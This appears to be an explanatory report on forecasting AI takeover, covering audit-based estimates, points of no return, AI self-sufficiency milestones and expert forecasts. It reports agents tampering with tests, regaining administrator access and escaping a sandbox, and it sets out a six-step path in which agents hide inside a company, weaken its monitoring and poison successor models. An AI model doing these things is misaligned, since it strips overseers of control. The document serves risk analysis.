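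A low rate of observed misbehaviour is also less reassuring than it seems. For every good path in the sample, there was a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely. That gap is small when the estimate of today's rate runs from 1 to 5 percent, so more data would not always distinguish the two. A high rate is more informative because the true share must be at least as high as the share auditors observe, such as 20 percent of AI work. By parity, observed misbehaviour in about a third of the sampled worlds differed from that of every good path by more than one percentage point.

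Such an early-warning system could therefore justify slowing down, but it could never prove that continuing was safe. It also could not identify a point of no return, because the model is unreliable where that point would most likely lie. EleutherAI designed the model for a large cooperative majority, and its equations don't account for uncooperative AI attacking or capturing cooperative AI, or for people changing course in response to the danger.

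The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a different approach, the Indications and Warning method, borrowed from intelligence agencies. Analysts decide in advance which observable signs would precede an event, then watch for them. The method doesn't require an estimate of leakage, but it doesn't predict how likely a loss of control is once a sign appears. Analysts could use EleutherAI's model to help choose which signs to watch.

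### Measurements that would narrow the forecast

The most practical proposal is to audit old models again with newer methods. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2.5 percent of a model's tasks at release, and later audits find 3.5, 4.5 and finally 5 percent, after which better methods find nothing more. The first audit probably caught about half of the misbehaviour. Repeating this for several generations of models would show how the true rate was changing, which would improve the estimates of leakage and self-reproduction.

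EleutherAI finds early support for the idea in Anthropic's published audits, where newer methods tend to give the same model a worse score. Those results have not yet levelled off, so they cannot show the true rate. If they did level off, it could be because auditors had found everything or because their methods had stopped improving. These comparisons would require developers to keep old models, along with their tools and a representative sample of their work. The results would always arrive late, so EleutherAI suggests using older, better-understood models for AI development instead of the newest ones.

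The share that people catch can also be estimated directly. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in AI agents' work and counting how many get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. The test gives a result within days, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

The rate of self-reproduction would be the most valuable quantity to measure and is probably the hardest. Researchers can trace a fault in a new model back to the system that caused it, or test whether particular traits survive from one model to the next. Each method covers only some of the routes by which a trait could spread, and the rate may change as soon as AI finds a better route. EleutherAI recommends making this measurement a research priority because its forecast depends heavily on the rate and it has almost no data on it.

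## Forecasts of a point of no return

People could lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover years before it happens. It is very hard to predict when that loss will occur, so most forecasters predict a milestone near it, such as the first AI population that could survive without people. Their forecasts range from a few years to half a century away, and people may not learn which are right until it is too late to act on them.

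### The last chance to act

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that people who want to reduce AI risk should plan around the point of no return, the day when they lose the ability to reduce it much. If that day comes in five years, a research plan that needs ten years to produce results will be too late to help much, even if AI systems do not rule the world until year fifteen.

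He gives three examples. In one, a company has safely contained a superhuman AI agent, but nobody knows how to make such agents trustworthy, and rivals will soon build and release their own. Conquest might take years, yet the only defence is another untrustworthy agent. In another, fairly weak AIs spread through the economy and improve faster than safety methods do. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

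The persuasion example shows that the point of no return can come before AIs are able to take over. Conversely, a population that could take over tomorrow might still leave people plenty of influence if its instances accepted correction. An estimate of takeover capability is therefore not enough to date the point of no return.

One objection is that influence declines gradually, so no single date exists. If the largest reduction in risk that any new plan could achieve halves every year, a quarter of today's influence would remain after 2 years and a tenth after 3.3. The date depends on what fraction counts as too little, a choice as arbitrary as EleutherAI's 10 percent line. It also depends on who is acting, since a president could still order data centres to shut down after a small research group had lost all its influence.

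Kokotajlo accepted from the start that influence might fade over several years and might already have begun to. He has since replied to critics that he meant the date relative to a particular group and its current influence, so the point comes when the group has lost most of that influence. This answers the complaint that people lost most of their influence long ago. But in the halving example, the point is always 3.3 years away, whether people ask in 2026 or in 2030. A usable forecast has to fix the group, the starting date and the fraction of influence lost. It should also allow for influence to grow, since people may understand the problem better later, or take it more seriously after an accident.

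A single date for the point of no return makes more sense when one event permanently removes an option. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives an example in a podcast interview (summarised in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If China stole a superintelligent AI while AI was rapidly improving itself, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

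### An AI population that needs nobody

Ajeya Cotra's preferred milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, which could carry on if every human died. In her January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she works through what this would require:

1. The AIs have to stay switched on. Robots must maintain the power supply, the chips, and the buildings that house them.
2. They have to make more copies. More efficient software would let existing chips run more AIs for a while. After that, robots must mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.
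3. They have to keep growing. This means replacing materials that run short, coping with heat and pollution from their own factories, and preparing for disasters such as geomagnetic storms. It would eventually take science that people have not yet discovered.

Cotra finds AI self-sufficiency easier to judge than "takeover" because it is fairly concrete and still closely connected to the danger. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also end their own existence. Defenders can also watch for attempts to reach self-sufficiency, because a model attempting a takeover would probably try to become less dependent on people.

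Under this definition, an AI that could run a chip factory does not count until it has the robots and the factory. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects companies throughout the AI supply chain to automate within about two years of having capable enough AI, and thinks anyone who expects otherwise substantively disagrees with her about the future.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. By her forecast, if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, the AIs could probably carry on for centuries. Nobody can run this test, and she expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and it is unclear whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable.

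The self-sufficiency milestone is an imperfect guide to the point of no return. The point could come earlier, since Cotra concedes that AIs might take over while they still needed people. It could also come later or never, because a self-sufficient AI population might keep obeying people.

### How many people do the AIs still need?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra suggests some weaker milestones. One is how many people an AI population of a given size needs to keep it running. Another is whether those people must be experts or could be anyone willing to follow an AI's instructions.

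Let H be the smallest number of people the AIs need, and R the number they could recruit or coerce. A population could keep itself going against everyone else's wishes only if

R ≥ H.

Self-sufficiency is the extreme case, where H is zero. Cotra guesses that H is in the tens of millions today. That gives people a lot of bargaining power, because a large enough strike would eventually stop the AIs. If H fell to a few thousand, a small group of collaborators or captives would be enough to keep the AIs running. H therefore measures human defences as well as AI's progress, and it could fall a long way before anyone noticed a takeover.

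Lee expects self-sufficiency to take much longer. He puts the chance of it within 20 years below 10 percent, gives a median of 50 years, and sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. His main reason is that machines spread slowly through the physical world. Six years before the debate, he reported on pavement delivery robots that already worked well and seemed about to become widespread, but they are still uncommon. Humanoid robots also lack hands as good as ours, and they would not be worth using if they needed repairs as often as a new elbow motor every week.

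Lee also argues that automating 99 percent of a job still leaves 1 percent for people to do, and that this work is scattered around the world. A mine in Chile, for example, would still need a person on site. He adds that much knowledge is unwritten. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

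Cotra replies that chip companies have strong financial reasons to train AI on that unwritten knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks software limits today's robots more than hardware does. She also finds it hard to dismiss the possibility that superintelligent AI could skip robots and design tiny self-replicating machines modelled on living cells.

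The date of a point of no return depends heavily on how many robots it requires. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They will have made about 10 million after ten years, but will need more than 13 years to make 100 million. If each robot lasts only a year, about 5 million will be working at the end of the tenth year. Cotra's date is plausible if a few million robots are enough. Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion, which would take longer unless production grew much faster.

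They disagree less about the weaker milestones. Lee accepts that AIs could in theory run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

### "More than 50% of the way"

Cotra (2026) published *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* two days after she and her colleagues released their investigation of the attack. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She presented this as her personal view.

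The figure describes a distance, from single agents that tampered with their own tests to AIs that rule the world, though it is easy to misread as a probability. Nobody has a scale for measuring that distance, and the second half could be much harder than the first. Cotra made a more useful claim in an explanation she added over the next two days, which Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes at length. She expects leading agents to be capable of a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. METR had already studied rogue deployments in May 2026.

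Her path from there to a takeover has roughly six steps:

1. Agents become motivated to keep a hidden foothold, after another jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness.
2. They start new agents inside the company that no person has launched.
3. The group weakens the company's security and monitoring so that it stays hidden.
4. It brings each new model into the group, by sending it instructions or by poisoning its training data.
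5. The company hands over more and more work to AI, until the group controls its operations and the development of future models.
6. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which lets the group seize physical power.

Cotra does not give a probability for each step. If each step had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole path would have a 26 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it would have less than a 2 percent chance. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on untested judgements, though AIs might also find other paths.

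The evidence for the first step is mixed. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says one of the most comforting facts about the July agents is that they hardly thought about people at all. The agents that regained administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July were so noisy that the security team quickly shut them down. But she thinks this carelessness could easily disappear. If the agents had read that people, not an automated scorer, would check their work, they might have put the same effort into fooling people.

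A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog accepts that the path to takeover is coherent but denies that the attack establishes it. The attack showed extreme persistence during one hacking test, not a lasting desire for power. The agents also lacked OpenAI's usual safeguards, as the company stresses. These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary agents would take the first step soon, but weaker reasons to doubt that agents could take the second. The reader also cites a case in which OpenAI gave a model a harmless programming task and told it to post the results only to a Slack channel. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then posted publicly on GitHub.

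The second step would need little hardware. Cotra imagines a foothold of 100 to 10,000 agents. By Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, 10,000 agents would need fewer than 700 chips, or about 0.14 percent of the chips OpenAI then used to run models. Cotra cannot rule out that agents can already take this step, and says her six-month forecast assumes no dramatic improvement in security. Platformer quotes the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks the July agents had enough access to set up a lasting deployment inside OpenAI but doubts that they did.

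Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blames the attack on OpenAI's neglect of basic engineering practices that she says could have prevented it. In her view, talk of autonomous AI helps the company avoid responsibility while making its products seem powerful. If she is right, companies could block the second step with ordinary security work, and Cotra's forecast is partly a prediction that they will not do it. A badly secured company is exposed whether or not the agents truly have intentions.

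Staying hidden may be the hardest part. If a company had a 10 percent chance of discovering the group each month, the group's chance of staying undetected would be about 28 percent over one year and 8 percent over two. Slower AI progress would therefore help defenders considerably. Cotra agrees that more time would help but doubts it would be decisive. Employees already expect AI agents to make careless mistakes, so they might not recognise sabotage, and they increasingly rely on AI to investigate AI. The monthly chance of discovery could also fall as more capable models joined the group.

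New models might refuse to join the group, or might report it. But no agent told a person about the July attack, which gives little reason to rely on informers. The last two steps depend more on people. Companies are already handing research to AI as fast as they can, but armed forces would have to come to depend on the same few models, and people would have to miss or ignore the problem throughout. Cotra is unsure when AI will start to improve itself very quickly.

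### Scenarios, games, panels and individuals

Forecasters who write a scenario have to say how one event leads to the next. Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. 80,000 Hours, in an interview with Kokotajlo, summarises it as a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 and takeover by 2030. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) says that in the scenario, the outcome depends on how the superhuman AI of 2027 turns out, but utopia or annihilation arrives only by 2030. The point of no return could thus come up to three years before either outcome, which fits Kokotajlo's older argument.

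Some of the scenario's speeds are guesses built on historical cases. Its estimate of how fast superintelligent AI could build a robot economy starts from the conversion of American factories in the Second World War and assumes that AI could manage the change about five times faster. Kokotajlo reasons that Elon Musk builds up industries perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, so human ability has not reached a limit, and a superintelligence should beat Musk by at least as much again. This is thin support for a factor of five, because one unusually successful businessman does not show how much faster mining or construction could go under better management. Before using robots, the AIs would pay millions of unskilled people and direct them by phone, much as in Cotra's weaker milestones.

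Events can prove the scenario's dates wrong but are unlikely to refute the view behind it. In September 2025 Kokotajlo told the interviewer Rodriguez that AGI could arrive by 2029. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. If 2027 passes without the events the scenario describes, its authors can reasonably say that it was one early version of a much wider forecast. A missed date would also not settle their dispute with their best-known opponents, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who, according to the Berkman Klein Center, regard AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity.

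Tabletop exercises replace the single author with players, who take the roles of governments, AI companies and sometimes the AIs. Published results usually describe how players behaved, and any count of outcomes needs careful interpretation. If the AIs win 6 games out of 20, that 30 percent rate depends on who played and on the organisers' rules, including how capable they made the AIs. The exercises are better suited to studying human defences, such as how long officials take to order a shutdown and whether they know who could carry it out.

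Expert panels give dates that others can check, but often for a milestone other than a point of no return. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) said 2047. Requiring success in every occupation makes these dates late, because a single occupation in which AI lags can delay the milestone. AIs might take over without having mastered psychotherapy, for example. The panel also answered in April and May, before the attack on Hugging Face.

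At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano forecast a high risk of takeover itself within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he defined takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the decisions that matter on Earth, with not even the US president able to stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer the lectures are named after, delivered a similarly grim message.

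An OpenAI board member put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). Christiano put the odds within three years near 50%, assuming AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026). In Patel's interview, Christiano also gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

The two one-year figures come close to separating takeover capability from the likely outcome. If a takeover requires AI of that power, then

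0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 30%

is the implied chance that such AI, once it exists, takes over before the year ends. The longer forecast implies that the danger grows. If the chance is 10 percent in the first year and 50 percent over three, it must average about 25 percent in each of the next two years, given no takeover before then. Both calculations treat the figures as if they rested on the same assumptions, which may not be true.

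| Forecast | What it predicts | Number given | Could events prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (scenario) | AGI, then a possible takeover | 2027 and 2030 | The dates, yes; the general view, hardly |
| Tabletop exercises | How people would respond to a crisis | Usually no date or probability | Only if a similar crisis occurs |
| Forecasting Research Institute (panel) | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Yes, soonest if the AI arrives early |
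| Cotra, January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI population | More likely than not within 10 years | Partly, since nobody can run the full test |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI population | Below 10% within 20 years | Yes, if one appears early |
| Cotra, August 2026 | Agents capable of a hidden rogue deployment | Likely within 6 months | Evaluators could test the ability, but a real deployment might stay hidden |
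| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10% in 1 year, near 50% in 3 if companies do not act | Barely, unless a takeover happens |

A year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against Christiano's one-year forecast. He gave that outcome a 90 percent chance, and a sceptic who put the risk of takeover at 1 percent would have given it 99 percent, so the result would favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. Three years without a takeover would favour a sceptic who had put the risk over that period at 5 percent by 1.9 to 1, but only if the companies had not acted. If Christiano is right, people may find out too late to act on the information.

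The dispute between Cotra and Lee is easier to learn from because it concerns things people can count long before any takeover. Both would watch humanoid robots over the next two to three years. Lee would shift his dates earlier if the robots became cheap, numerous and easy to repair faster than he expects, even if their hands stayed clumsy. Cotra would shift hers later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants researchers to map every stage of AI production, from mines to power plants, and record how many people each stage still needs.
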